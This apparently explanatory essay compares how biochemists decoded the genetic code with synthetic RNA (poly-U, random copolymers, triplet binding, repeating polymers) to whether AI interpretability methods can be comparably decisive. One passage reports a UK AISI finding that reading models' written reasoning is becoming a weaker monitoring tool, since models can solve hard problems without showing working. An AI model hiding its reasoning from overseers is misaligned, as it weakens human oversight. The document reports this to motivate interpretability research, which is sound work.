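# What made the genetic code experiments decisive, and whether any AI interpretability method matches them

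## What are the genetic code and mechanistic interpretability, and why compare them?

The genetic code is the set of rules by which a cell translates the sequence of an RNA molecule into the sequence of a protein. Three consecutive letters of RNA specify one amino acid or mark the end of the protein. RNA has four letters, so there are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 triplets, and between 1961 and 1966 biochemists found out what each one stands for.

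Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that examines the numbers inside a trained neural network to try to explain how it produces its outputs. Nobody designed the internal symbols of cells or trained networks, so there is no manual to consult. After most of a decade of guessing, biologists used a new kind of experiment to produce a complete table of the genetic code. It is much less clear whether interpretability has a comparable method.

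### The coding problem in early 1961

Proteins do most of the chemical work in a cell. A protein is a chain of amino acids, small molecules that come in twenty common kinds. The order of the amino acids determines how the chain folds, and so what the protein does. The number twenty was still fairly new. In his Nobel lecture, *On the Genetic Code*, Francis Crick (1962) said that he and James Watson drew up the accepted list in the summer of 1953, shortly after they worked out the double-helix structure of DNA.

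DNA specifies the order of the amino acids. It is a long chain of four kinds of base: adenine (A), guanine (G), cytosine (C) and thymine (T). RNA is chemically similar, but it is usually a single strand and has uracil (U) in place of thymine.

To make a protein, a cell copies a gene from DNA into messenger RNA, which goes to a ribosome, the particle that assembles the protein. Transfer RNAs bring the amino acids. Each transfer RNA carries a particular amino acid at one end and has three bases at the other that pair with three bases on the messenger RNA (A pairs with U, and G with C). For example, a transfer RNA with the bases AAA attaches where the messenger RNA has UUU. The ribosome then joins the amino acid to the growing protein chain, and the empty transfer RNA drops off.

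The National Library of Medicine's *Defining the Genetic Coding Problem, 1954-1957* traces this idea to a note that Crick circulated to the RNA Tie Club in January 1955. The physicist George Gamow had gathered the club's twenty scientists, one for each amino acid. Crick doubted that DNA or RNA had a shape intricate enough to hold twenty different amino acids, so he proposed a separate adaptor molecule for each. Experiments soon confirmed that the adaptors exist.

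The code itself was still unknown. Four bases can form only 16 pairs, too few for 20 amino acids, but they can form 64 triplets, far more than needed. Biologists call the group of bases that specifies one amino acid a codon. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Translating the Code of Life and the Nobel Prize, 1962-1968*, Sydney Brenner coined the word in the late 1950s, before anyone had established what the units were.

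Because there are more triplets than amino acids, theorists looked for a rule that would produce exactly 20. Gamow had conjectured that proteins form directly on DNA, which he thought had twenty different cavities along its length. Another proposal, the combination code, ignored the order of the bases within a triplet. That leaves 4 combinations with three identical bases, 12 with two alike and one different, and 4 with all three different, making 20, which matches the number of amino acids only by coincidence. By the end of 1962 Crick thought the experimental results would fit such a code only with "very special pleading". He also warned that the real code might be the product of historical accidents, in which case nobody could deduce it from logic and each codon would have to be proved separately.

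In early 1961, biologists were unsure how cells used RNA to make protein, as well as what the code table contained. Marshall Nirenberg recalled in his Nobel lecture, *The genetic code* (1968), that the idea of RNA as the template for protein was well established but lacked direct biochemical evidence, and that the role of transfer RNA was still controversial. In March 1961, he and his colleague Heinrich Matthaei still thought that ribosomal RNA, which is part of the ribosome itself, might be the messenger. Two other teams did not announce the isolation of the real messenger until May, according to the historical review *Discovering, Integrating, and Reinterpreting the Molecular Logic of Life*.

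The coding question was easy to state: which RNA letters stand for which of the twenty amino acids? Nobody had answered it for even one amino acid until 27 May 1961. On that date, according to the American Chemical Society's *Deciphering the Genetic Code*, an experiment showed that an artificial RNA with U at every position produced a chain of the amino acid phenylalanine. Nirenberg estimated that deciphering the whole code took about six years.

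### What is inside a language model

The networks that matter most here are language models, which predict how a text continues. A model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers called the token's activation. The list has several hundred entries in small models and many thousands in large ones.

The activations then pass through a stack of layers, each of which usually has two parts. The attention part moves information between tokens, so the activation for "it" can include information about the noun it refers to. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) part works on each token's activation separately. Both parts add their results to the activation. After the last layer, the model converts the final activation into a probability for every possible next token.

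What each part computes depends on the model's weights, and a large model has many billions of them. The weights stay the same for every text, while the activations differ for every token of every text. Training sets the weights by starting from random values and repeatedly adjusting them to improve the predictions. The random starting point is called the seed. Two runs that differ only in their seeds generally end with different weights, even when the resulting networks behave much alike. Several interpretability tools are themselves small trained networks, so they have seeds too.

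A researcher who has a model's weights can record every activation exactly and change any of them, which no biochemist could do with a cell in 1961. The difficulty is that the researcher does not know what the activations represent.

### Features and superposition

Most current work assumes that the meaningful unit is a feature, a direction in the space of activations that represents one property of the input or the computation. A simpler approach is to look at single entries of the activations, or single units of an MLP (neurons), and ask what makes each one large. This often gives no clear answer because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things.

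A toy case shows what that means. Suppose an activation has only two entries. Let the feature "is in French" have the direction (1, 0) and the feature "mentions a dog" the direction (0, 1). A text that is plainly French and has a passing reference to a dog might then give

(2, 0.5) = 2 × (1, 0) + 0.5 × (0, 1).

The activation is a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by how strongly its feature is present. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), gives the general form as h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + f_d w_d, where h is the activation, each w is a feature's direction and each f is that feature's strength.

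In two dimensions, only two directions can be at right angles to each other, so a third feature, such as "is about cooking", has to overlap with the first two. If its direction is (0.6, 0.8), an English recipe with no dogs in it produces the activation (0.6, 0.8). To read off the French feature, a researcher multiplies the activation by the French direction entry by entry and adds the results: 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.6. The French feature reads 0.6 even though the recipe contains no French, and the same procedure gives 0.8 for the dog feature. These false signals are called interference.

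In superposition, a network represents more features than it has dimensions. This works when features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs, so overlapping features seldom occur together. In an extreme case, a single number represents two features, with positive values for the first and negative values for the second. This fails only when both features are present at once. Shi and colleagues report that as two such features become rarer, a simple nonlinear rule recovers both almost perfectly, while any linear rule leaves at least half of the variance of each unexplained.

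The gap grows in larger spaces. In theoretical models, a single linear readout that works for every combination of active features needs an activation whose length grows almost as fast as the square of the number of features active at once. Methods that search for the sparsest explanation need only a length proportional to that number, up to a logarithmic factor. So a network can pack in many features, provided the method used to read them back is sophisticated enough.

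Researchers interpreting a trained network usually don't know its features and have to estimate them. In the toy case, (0.6, 0.8) could be one cooking feature at strength 1, or French at 0.6 together with a dog at 0.8. A preference for sparse explanations favors the single cooking feature, but this is an assumption about how the network works. Polysemantic neurons also don't prove that superposition is present because, as Shi and colleagues point out, features at perfect right angles produce mixed neurons too if their directions are tilted away from the individual entries.

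### What interpretability is for

According to a 2025 survey by Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations, researchers want to use mechanistic interpretability to predict unexpected behaviour and new capabilities before they appear in use, and to find the causes of known faults so that developers can correct them. Some of their questions are hard to settle from behaviour alone. For instance, when a model seems to plan ahead, an observer who sees only the text cannot easily tell planning from a good imitation of it.

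In one example, the model Gemma-2 (2B) was given "The state containing Dallas has its capital in". It activated features for Texas and then features that promote the answer "Austin". So the model used the intermediate step, but there were also shortcut paths straight from Dallas to Austin, a combination that can't be seen from the correct answer alone.

To check such an account, researchers use interventions, which are deliberate changes to a model's internal values. They can push an activation further along a feature's direction (steering), remove a component (ablation), or paste in an activation from a different text (activation patching), then see what changes downstream. Hanna and Mueller, whose work the survey describes, studied sentence openings such as "Because the suspect changed the file". Here "the file" may be what the suspect changed or the start of a new clause, as in "the file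 was discarded". They found features in Llama-3.2 (1B) that track where clauses end, and altering those features changed how the model continued the sentence.

This is somewhat urgent because the main alternative is getting weaker. People now oversee AI systems largely by watching their actions and reading the reasoning they write out before answering. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, reports that several properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news account of the findings, in one test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved, without writing out any working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes; the limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes.

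If a model can do that much without writing anything down, looking inside it becomes more valuable. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says interpretability could replace or even surpass reading a model's written reasoning, but that its methods "do not yet meet this bar". How soon they might meet it depends partly on whether the field has methods that can settle questions rather than only suggest answers.

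### The comparison with biology

Interpretability researchers themselves compare their field to biology. In the opening of the 2025 survey, Jack Lindsey, Neel Nanda and Tom McGrath argue that AI models, like organisms, have mechanisms that emerge without anyone programming them, so understanding them "more closely resembles a natural science" than engineering. They note that classical genetics and the theory of evolution grew out of observing what was visible on the surface. They compare methods that search a model for features without a prior hypothesis to cataloguing finch beaks. They also think the field has spent long enough building microscopes and can now do some biology with the ones it has.

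They have a broad range of biology in mind, though, and expect to need a patchwork of models and tools at different levels, much as biologists use different methods to study molecules, whole systems and ecologies. The genetic code is a narrower and more demanding comparison, since it was a single problem that experiments settled codon by codon. It may also be an unfair comparison, because most of biology never had a table like the codon table to fill in.

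One proposal is that the code experiments were decisive because of four features:

- Defined inputs: the experimenters knew and controlled the relevant content of what they put into the test.
- Direct readouts: the measurement answered the question with little interpretation between the signal and the conclusion.
- A finite answer table: there was a list of questions, fixed in advance, whose complete answers would settle the problem.
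- Quick replication: other laboratories soon obtained the same answers, with the same instrument or a different one.

How much did each of these matter between 1961 and 1966, and does any present method for reading neural networks have them?

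## How did synthetic RNA reveal what each code word means?

Biochemists worked out the codon table through four kinds of experiment, which differed mainly in the RNA they used. They began with RNA made of one repeated letter, then tried several letters in random order. After that they used isolated triplets alongside long chains with a repeating pattern. Most of the finished table rests on a combination of these experiments, because each kind had gaps that another could fill.

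### One letter repeated: poly-U

The first experiments used a cell-free system, an extract of broken bacteria that still makes protein. Nirenberg and Matthaei prepared it by grinding *Escherichia coli*, a common gut bacterium, with alumina powder and spinning the mixture in a centrifuge to remove the debris (*The Dependence of Cell-Free Protein Synthesis in E. coli*, 1961). The remaining liquid held ribosomes, transfer RNAs and the enzymes that attach amino acids to the transfer RNAs. It kept making protein when supplied with amino acids and ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells.

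The extract also made protein when nobody had added RNA, because fresh extract contains the bacterium's own DNA and messenger RNA. This background would hide a small effect from added RNA, so the experimenters added an enzyme that destroys DNA and warmed the extract for 40 minutes before using it. Without DNA, the extract could not make new messenger RNA, and the existing messenger RNA soon ran out. Protein synthesis then depended almost entirely on the RNA they added.

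They made one amino acid radioactive with carbon-14. At the end of the run, they added an acid that makes protein clump together and leaves loose amino acids dissolved. They washed the clumps and measured their radioactivity in counts per minute per milligram of protein. A rise in the count meant the extract had built the radioactive amino acid into protein.

Some improvements made the test fast. The extracts survived freezing, so one large batch could serve many experiments, and preincubation made a real signal stand out. Nirenberg also found he could wash the protein on a filter and skip the usual rounds of centrifuging. In his memoir *Deciphering the genetic code* (2004), he estimates that these changes together let the laboratory do in one day what had taken eight to ten. In his Nobel lecture, he credited the filter alone with a roughly fourfold saving.

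The pair first tried natural RNA from ribosomes. It raised the incorporation of all seven amino acids they tested; valine incorporation, for example, rose from 25 counts to 137. This was good evidence that protein synthesis needs an RNA template, but they could learn nothing about the code from it, because natural RNA contains many different codons in an unknown order.

Poly-U, an RNA with U at every position, was a much more informative input. Nirenberg asked Matthaei to prepare 20 solutions, each with one radioactive amino acid and 19 ordinary ones, and left for a month's work in Berkeley. Matthaei telephoned him there to say that poly-U stimulated only phenylalanine. The published paper gives these counts, with some of the other amino acids pooled:

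| Radioactive amino acids in the tube | Without poly-U | With poly-U |
|---|---|---|
| Phenylalanine | 68 | 38,300 |
| Glycine, alanine, serine, aspartic acid, glutamic acid | 20 | 33 |
| Leucine, valine, lysine and eight others | 276 | 899 |
| Cysteine | 95 | 113 |

The phenylalanine count rose about 560-fold. No other count came close, although the pool containing leucine did go up. When the group tested the amino acids one at a time, leucine gave a small but real signal. *Approximation of genetic code via cell-free protein synthesis directed by template RNA* (Nirenberg, Matthaei and colleagues, 1963) put it at 3% of the phenylalanine signal. The likely cause is misreading, since ribosomes in an extract make mistakes and, under poor conditions, sometimes read UUU as leucine or isoleucine.

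Controls tested whether the extract was making protein in the normal way and whether the U's were responsible for the high count. In one run, the full mixture gave 29,500 counts. Leaving out the ribosomes reduced this to 52, and leaving out the ATP supply reduced it to 83. An enzyme that destroys RNA reduced it to 120, while one that destroys DNA barely changed it. Puromycin, an antibiotic that interferes with protein synthesis, cut it by about three quarters. The signal therefore depended on the same machinery as ordinary protein synthesis.

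Other RNAs did not work in place of poly-U. Poly-A gave 50 counts and poly-C 38, against 44 with no RNA, and unlinked U units had no effect either. Poly-U stopped working when the experimenters mixed it with poly-A, because the two pair up into a helix and the ribosome needs a single strand. Finally, the extract incorporated just as much phenylalanine when they left out the mixture of other amino acids, which suggests that the protein contained none of them.

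Nirenberg still thought that nobody would believe the result unless they identified the product. Hardly anything dissolves a chain made only of phenylalanine, so they needed to know something about its chemistry. He went downstairs to ask a colleague and found only a visitor, Michael Sela, who knew that it dissolves in hydrobromic acid mixed with concentrated acetic acid. Sela had discovered this when he added the mixture to some by mistake. Nirenberg and Matthaei's product also dissolved in the mixture and, like the authentic material, did not dissolve in 16 other liquids. When they purified the product and broke it down completely, the only radioactive substance they found was phenylalanine.

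They concluded that one or more U's stood for phenylalanine, but added that they did not know how many. One way to find out is to divide the number of U's in the tube by the number of phenylalanines in the product. In a triplet code, this ratio should be 3 if the ribosome reads each RNA once. It was about 1.5. A triplet code could still produce this ratio, because ribosomes can read the same RNA several times, and the group's later experiments suggested that they did. This measurement therefore could not establish the codon's length.

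Poly-C produced a chain of proline and poly-A a chain of lysine, although two other laboratories had tried poly-A earlier and missed its product. Poly-G produced nothing detectable, probably because it folds up on itself. Single-letter RNAs, including poly-U, could therefore fill in only three of the 64 entries in the codon table, once other evidence had shown that codons are triplets.

### Letters in random order

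To decode the other codons, biochemists needed RNA with more than one kind of letter. Nobody could yet make a long RNA with a chosen sequence, but polynucleotide phosphorylase, an enzyme that Marianne Grunberg-Manago and Severo Ochoa had discovered in the 1950s, would join letters in random order. Experimenters could control the proportions of the letters by changing the mixture they gave the enzyme, and could check them afterwards by chemical analysis. Nirenberg's and Ochoa's laboratories both used these RNAs, called random copolymers, between 1961 and 1964.

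The method works by comparing frequencies. Suppose an RNA contains five A's for every C. Any given position is then A with probability 5/6 and C with probability 1/6, and the probability of a triplet is the product of the probabilities of its letters:

- AAA: 5/6 × 5/6 × 5/6 = 125/216, or 57.9%
- AAC, ACA and CAA: 25/216, or 11.6% each
- ACC, CAC and CCA: 5/216, or 2.3% each
- CCC: 1/216, or 0.5%

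The experimenter adds this RNA to the cell-free system and measures how much of each amino acid goes into protein. Experiments with poly-A have already shown that AAA means lysine, so the other amino acids can be compared with lysine. If the protein contains one fifth as much asparagine as lysine, asparagine probably has a codon with two A's and one C, because each such codon is one fifth as common in the RNA as AAA (11.6% versus 57.9%). An amino acid at one twenty-fifth of the lysine level probably has a codon with one A and two C's.

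This experiment can show a codon's composition but not the order of its letters, however accurate the measurements. AAC, ACA and CAA have the same frequency because multiplication gives the same answer in any order. Adding more C to the RNA doesn't help, because all three frequencies change together. Nirenberg and colleagues compared the problem to an anagram in which they knew the letters but not their arrangement.

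Nirenberg, Jones and colleagues (1963), in *On the Coding of Genetic Information*, report a real case, an RNA with 47% A and 53% C. It led the extract to incorporate six amino acids. Their shares of the total, next to the predictions for the codon compositions that the group eventually assigned, were:

| Amino acid | Measured share | Assigned codon composition | Predicted share |
|---|---|---|---|
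| Lysine | 10.9% | AAA | 10.4% |
| Asparagine | 11.4% | two A's, one C | 11.7% |
| Glutamine | 9.3% | two A's, one C | 11.7% |
| Histidine | 9.4% | one A, two C's | 13.2% |
| Threonine | 26.3% | one codon of each mixed type | 24.9% |
| Proline | 32.6% | CCC, and one codon with one A and two C's | 28.1% |

The table is evidence against a two-letter code, because A and C form only four pairs (AA, AC, CA and CC) but eight triplets, which are enough to code for the six amino acids.

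The individual assignments are less certain than the overall fit might suggest. When an RNA has almost equal amounts of A and C, all eight triplets have similar frequencies, and histidine's 9.4% is closer to the prediction for AAA than to the prediction for its own codon's composition, one A and two C's. The group therefore made five RNAs with different proportions of A and C and looked at how each amino acid's share changed. A codon with one A and two C's should be most common when the RNA is two thirds C, and a codon with two A's and one C should be most common when it is one third C. Histidine's share followed the first pattern, and the shares of asparagine and glutamine followed the second.

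The threonine results also could not rule out a code that mixes pairs and triplets. Let a and c be the fractions of A and C, with a + c = 1. If threonine has one codon with two A's and one C, and another with one A and two C's, its expected share is a²c + ac² = ac(a + c) = ac. That is also the expected frequency of the two-letter word AC, so the two hypotheses predict the same amount of threonine at every mixture. The group thought a uniform triplet code more likely.

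By 1963 this approach had given approximate compositions for about 50 of the 64 codons. It had also shown that the code is degenerate, meaning that several codons can stand for the same amino acid. For instance, RNAs made from U and C led to leucine being added to protein, and so did RNAs made from U and G.

The early lists also contained mistakes. Nearly every codon in them had a U, mostly because RNAs without U had given weak signals in the tests so far, as Nirenberg, Matthaei and colleagues suspected at the time. Their list assigned a codon made of U, G and A to glutamic acid, based on a signal three times the predicted size, but the codons for glutamic acid are GAA and GAG.

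### Isolated triplets: the binding assay

Finding the order of the letters required a different measurement. Two other groups had noticed that poly-U makes phenylalanine's transfer RNA attach to ribosomes before any protein forms. Nirenberg wondered how short an RNA could be and still have this effect. If three letters were enough, he could skip protein synthesis and test which transfer RNA a triplet brings to the ribosome.

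He and Philip Leder developed a quick way to test this. They mixed washed ribosomes, a short RNA and transfer RNAs carrying one radioactive amino acid. After a few minutes they diluted the mixture with cold buffer and poured it through a disc of cellulose nitrate. Ribosomes stick to the disc, along with any transfer RNA attached to them, while unattached transfer RNA washes through. The radioactivity left on the disc shows how much of the radioactive transfer RNA the short RNA caused to bind to the ribosomes.

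*The RNA Code and Protein Synthesis* (Nirenberg, Caskey and colleagues, 1966) reports the basic test with poly-U. The disc retained 5.99 picomoles of phenylalanine's transfer RNA with poly-U and 0.12 without it. It retained none when ribosomes were absent, so the disc was not simply catching loose transfer RNA.

The first trial with short RNAs used samples that a colleague, Leon Heppel, already had. UUU made phenylalanine's transfer RNA bind to the ribosomes, and UU had no effect. Nirenberg and Leder (1964), in *RNA Codewords and Protein Synthesis*, report the same pattern for AAA with lysine and CCC with proline. Above the background level, ribosomes bound 0.01 picomoles of lysine's transfer RNA with AA and 1.92 with AAA. Chains of four and five A's did no better than three, but six A's raised the figure to 2.71, perhaps because two transfer RNAs can then sit side by side. These results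 demonstrate a triplet code much more directly than the frequency arguments did.

A small exception was the two-letter sequence UC, which weakly attracted serine's transfer RNA when it had an extra phosphate group on its front end. All four triplets beginning with UC stand for serine in the finished table, so those two letters are enough to identify the amino acid.

The binding assay could distinguish triplets that contain the same bases in different orders. Nirenberg's group broke up an RNA made of U and G to obtain the three triplets with two U's and one G. GUU bound valine's transfer RNA, UGU bound cysteine's and UUG bound leucine's. The earlier experiments with random copolymers could not have told these triplets apart, because all three are equally common in a random copolymer whatever its proportions of U and G.

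After that, the hard part was obtaining the triplets, most of which nobody had ever made or isolated. Leder saw an advertisement for all 16 two-letter RNAs at $1,500 each, and the laboratory bought them all. Only 15 arrived, because US Customs had confiscated one and used it up testing for drugs. The group then used enzymes to lengthen the pairs. Polynucleotide phosphorylase could add a U to the end of AG to make AGU. A pancreatic enzyme that normally cuts RNA could add the U to the front to make UAG if the solution contained a lot of methanol. Meanwhile, the chemist Har Gobind Khorana and his colleagues at the University of Wisconsin made all 64 triplets by chemical synthesis.

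Testing 64 triplets against 20 amino acids means 1,280 combinations. According to Nirenberg's memoir, he and ten colleagues took about a year to make the triplets and test them. For each test they used a complete set of transfer RNAs with one radioactive amino acid and 19 ordinary ones. They thought it important to test every triplet against all 20 amino acids, since a weak response from one means little without the others for comparison.

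Nirenberg, Leder and colleagues (1965) report results for 26 triplets and 19 amino acids in *RNA Codewords and Protein Synthesis, VII*. Most triplets clearly matched one amino acid. ACU, for example, raised the binding of threonine's transfer RNA by 0.63 picomoles and raised no other amino acid's by more than a few hundredths. ACC, ACA and ACG also bound threonine's transfer RNA. This resolved the threonine problem from the random copolymers, because the combined frequency of ACA and ACC equals that of the pair AC.

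Six triplets (UAA, UAG, UGA, CUU, CUC and AGA) gave less clear results, with little binding or slight binding of more than one transfer RNA. The group considered whether these might be nonsense codons, which stand for no amino acid. UAA, UAG and UGA were, but CUU and CUC code for leucine and AGA codes for arginine. Those three simply worked badly in this test, so a weak result alone did not show that a codon had no meaning.

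### Repeating patterns

Khorana's group instead made long RNAs whose entire sequence they knew. In his Nobel lecture, *Nucleic acid synthesis in the study of the genetic code* (1968), Khorana explains that chemists at the time could build RNA only a few letters long, but DNA of 10 to 15 letters. So the group used chemistry to make short pieces of DNA with a repeating pattern, then used enzymes to make long RNAs from them.

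For the pattern UCUCUC, they synthesised a short DNA strand of alternating T and C, and a matching strand of alternating A and G. DNA polymerase, an enzyme that copies DNA, extended these into long double strands with the same pattern. They then added RNA polymerase, which copies DNA into RNA, and gave it only U and C. The enzyme could copy the A-and-G strand with those letters but not the other strand, so it made a long RNA of alternating U and C.

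Khorana used repeats partly by accident. He had wanted RNA copies of the same length as the short DNA, and was discouraged when the enzyme kept slipping and produced chains of more than 100 letters. Then he realised that slipping does no harm if the sequence repeats. Repeats also helped in crude extracts, which contain enzymes that cut up RNA and protein. A piece cut from UCUCUCUC still has the same pattern, so the experiment can still work after a good deal of damage.

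A ribosome reading this RNA three letters at a time meets

UCU CUC UCU CUC UCU CUC …

and the protein should therefore alternate between two amino acids. If the ribosome starts one letter later it meets CUC first, but the alternation is the same. Khorana's group found exactly this. The extract incorporated only serine and leucine, in equal amounts, and it needed both to make the chain. Khorana reported the serine-leucine-serine-leucine product in a letter to Crick that the National Library of Medicine describes.

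The result also constrains codon length. Two-letter codons would read UC UC UC and four-letter codons would read UCUC UCUC, so either would give a chain of a single amino acid. Only an odd number of letters produces alternation. RNAs that repeat a three-letter unit add a second constraint. The ribosome can read UUCUUCUUC as UUC UUC UUC, UCU UCU UCU or CUU CUU CUU, depending on where it starts. If codon length is a multiple of three, this should produce up to three chains, each made of one amino acid. Khorana's group generally got three such chains. Three is the simplest length that is both odd and a multiple of three.

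The extracts in most of these experiments contained unusually high levels of magnesium, which let ribosomes begin reading at any point. Without the extra magnesium, many of the repeating RNAs would have produced no protein.

RNAs with a four-letter repeat gave proteins with a repeating unit of four amino acids, as the triplet code predicts. The order of those amino acids also showed which end of the RNA the ribosome reads first. Khorana said all the predictions about repeating polymers had held "without a single exception".

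The alternating polymer would yield the same protein whether UCU means serine and CUC leucine or the reverse, so it does not show which codon goes with which amino acid.

Sometimes a second polymer can resolve this. A polymer of alternating A and C contains the codons ACA and CAC, and it produces threonine and histidine. A polymer that repeats CAA contains the codons CAA, AAC and ACA, which stand for glutamine, asparagine and threonine in the finished table. The two polymers share only one codon, ACA, and one amino acid, threonine, so ACA must code for threonine and CAC for histidine.

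The same method fails for serine and leucine. The obvious second polymer, a repeat of UUC, shares the codon UCU with the alternating polymer. Its three codons stand for phenylalanine, serine and leucine, so both candidates for UCU appear again and the experimenter still can't tell which is correct.

In the binding assay, UCU raised the binding of serine's transfer RNA by 1.27 picomoles, so UCU means serine, and CUC, the other codon in the alternating polymer, must mean leucine. Assigning CUC required both methods. It was one of the triplets that gave little response in the binding assay, and on that evidence alone it might have been nonsense, but the polymer showed that it does stand for an amino acid.

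Binding could also distinguish code words that have the same letters in different orders. Khorana gives the example of AAG, AGA and GAA, one of which stands for lysine. Of the three, only AAG made lysine's transfer RNA bind strongly, as AAA had done before. He nevertheless thought the technique was not completely reliable, and said most of the code came from combining it with the repeating polymers, often with evidence from living cells as well.

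### Stop and start codons

Three triplets, UAA, UAG and UGA, do not stand for any amino acid. When a ribosome reaches one of these stop codons, it releases the finished protein. Stop codons were harder to establish than ordinary codons because the tests described so far measured the incorporation or binding of an amino acid, and a stop codon produces neither. A faulty sample or a codon that works poorly in the assay could give much the same result.

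The first good evidence for stop codons came from genetics. Some mutations in a virus that infects bacteria cut its proteins short. Sydney Brenner and his colleagues found that the length of the shortened protein depends on where in the gene the mutation lies, as expected if the mutation turns an ordinary codon into a stop signal. Brenner's group and Alan Garen's identified UAG and UAA as stop codons by working out which letter changes could produce these mutations. Nirenberg and colleagues' binding results from 1965 agreed with this, since neither triplet raised the binding of any transfer RNA by more than about 0.12 picomoles, compared with 1.00 for AUG and methionine's transfer RNA.

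Khorana's polymers provided a different sort of check, since they could show a protein stopping. Take a repeat of GUAA. Read in triplets, it gives

GUA AGU AAG UAA GUA AGU AAG UAA …

In the finished table this reads valine, serine, lysine, stop, and then repeats, so the extract should make pieces three amino acids long and no continuous protein. Two polymers with a stop codon at every fourth triplet did give these short pieces. Stop codons also affected two of the three-letter repeats. The repeat of UAG can be read as a series of UAG, AGU or GUA codons, but the extract made only two kinds of chain from it, each built from a single amino acid, because UAG is a stop codon. The repeat of AUG also gave only two kinds, because one of its three codons is the stop codon UGA.

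UGA took the longest to settle. In their 1966 paper, Nirenberg, Caskey and colleagues still listed it as a codon for cysteine, with a question mark. Brenner's group identified it as a stop codon in 1967.

By 1968 Nirenberg's laboratory had a test in which a stop codon gives a positive signal. Thomas Caskey and his colleagues prepared ribosomes holding a transfer RNA with a radioactive amino acid. When they added a stop triplet and a protein called a release factor, the amino acid came loose. They found two release factors in *E. coli*, one that worked with UAA or UAG and another that worked with UAA or UGA. Stop codons are therefore recognised by specific proteins, not transfer RNAs, which explains why the binding assay had found almost nothing for them.

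Kjeld Marcker and Frederick Sanger discovered the special transfer RNA that bacteria use to begin a protein. It carries methionine with a small chemical group, formyl, attached. Brian Clark and Marcker showed that it recognises the start codon AUG, which elsewhere in a message stands for ordinary methionine.

Khorana's group tested this by lowering the magnesium so that ribosomes could no longer begin anywhere on the RNA. The extract then responded only to RNAs containing a codon that the special transfer RNA recognises. One of these was the alternating polymer of U and G, which reads as GUG UGU GUG UGU. At high magnesium it made a chain of alternating valine and cysteine. At low magnesium the chain began with formylmethionine, followed by cysteine and then valine. The first GUG had produced formylmethionine and the next one valine. So GUG is a start codon at the beginning of a message and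 a valine codon further along.

### The table

The table below combines these results. Rows show the first letter of the codon and columns the second; x stands for any of the four letters.

| First letter | Second letter U | Second letter C | Second letter A | Second letter G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **U** | UUU, UUC: phenylalanine; UUA, UUG: leucine | UCx: serine | UAU, UAC: tyrosine; UAA, UAG: stop | UGU, UGC: cysteine; UGA: stop; UGG: tryptophan |
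| **C** | CUx: leucine | CCx: proline | CAU, CAC: histidine; CAA, CAG: glutamine | CGx: arginine |
| **A** | AUU, AUC, AUA: isoleucine; AUG: methionine, start | ACx: threonine | AAU, AAC: asparagine; AAA, AAG: lysine | AGU, AGC: serine; AGA, AGG: arginine |
| **G** | GUx: valine (GUG also start) | GCx: alanine | GAU, GAC: aspartic acid; GAA, GAG: glutamic acid | GGx: glycine |

Sixty-one codons stand for amino acids and three for stop. Leucine, serine and arginine have six codons each, while methionine and tryptophan have only one each. Codons for the same amino acid mostly differ in the third letter, and a single transfer RNA can often recognise more than one of them. For example, Leder and Nirenberg found that a purified transfer RNA for alanine from yeast recognised GCU, GCC and GCA.

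The version that Nirenberg and colleagues published in 1966 was nearly the same, but it had question marks against UAA, UAG and UGA, and another against UUA, which they had tentatively assigned to leucine. They also marked which entries had weak binding and which agreed with the compositions from random copolymers. Biochemists had proposed 53 compositions by 1963, 14 of them tentatively, and the triplets confirmed 46 of the 53. That is a respectable record for an indirect method, though about one in eight of its answers had failed to hold up or still lacked confirmation.

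Nearly all of this work used *E. coli*. When Nirenberg, Caskey and Richard Marshall tried transfer RNAs from a toad and from guinea pig liver, they found almost the same assignments, with some differences in how strongly particular codons worked. By the end of 1968, Khorana thought none of the assignments was likely to change. He said biochemists had solved how the order of letters in RNA corresponds to the order of amino acids in protein, but they still had much to learn about how the cell carries out the translation.

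## Which features of those experiments made them decisive?

The history of the code includes several cases where one of the four proposed features was missing, and these help show how much each feature mattered. Defined inputs seem to have mattered most. The readouts were less direct than they look in hindsight, and nobody knew for certain that the table had 64 entries until biochemists had filled in a good part of it. Replication helped mainly when the second laboratory used a different method.

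### Half-defined inputs

Experiments with random copolymers make a good test because they changed only the input. The extract, the radioactive amino acids and the acid wash were much the same as in the poly-U experiment, but the experimenters knew only the proportions of the letters in the RNA, not their order. Two capable laboratories worked this way from 1961 to 1964 and could not find the letter order of a single mixed codon. At the end of 1962, Crick thought that most of the evidence for particular codons "falls short of proof in almost all cases".

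Half-defined inputs also led people to wrong conclusions. Some biochemists at first suspected that every codon had to contain a U, as nearly all those in the early lists did. Crick found this implausible on theoretical grounds. Mark Bretscher and Marianne Grunberg-Manago then showed that an RNA made only of C and A led the extract to incorporate several amino acids.

A second mistake was about the direction in which the ribosome reads RNA. The two ends of an RNA chain differ chemically, and biochemists write one of them on the left by convention. Early experiments to find out where the ribosome starts used RNAs whose sequence was known at only one end. In 1962 Crick mistakenly took this evidence, along with some unpublished work, to suggest that the protein begins at the right-hand end. According to his Croonian Lecture of 1966, a long run of A's with a single C at the right-hand end produced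 a chain of lysines with some asparagine at its finishing end, so the ribosome reads from left to right. The mistake could have been serious, because a codon read as AAC in one direction is CAA in the other, and those two stand for different amino acids.

### Readouts that missed a real signal

Two laboratories had a chance to decode the first codon before Nirenberg and Matthaei did. Mirko Beljansky spent a year's sabbatical in Ochoa's laboratory trying to make an extract translate poly-A, and Alfred Tissières tried the same in James Watson's laboratory. Neither saw a product. Nirenberg explains in his memoir that the product, a chain of lysines, is basic and does not clump in trichloroacetic acid, the usual acid for collecting protein, so the experimenters washed it away.

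Their input was as well defined as poly-U, so a defined input was not enough. Nirenberg and Matthaei used the same acid, but a chain of phenylalanines clumps in that acid. If UUU had coded for lysine, they would probably have seen nothing either. By the end of 1962, Ochoa's group had found that poly-A does stimulate lysine incorporation.

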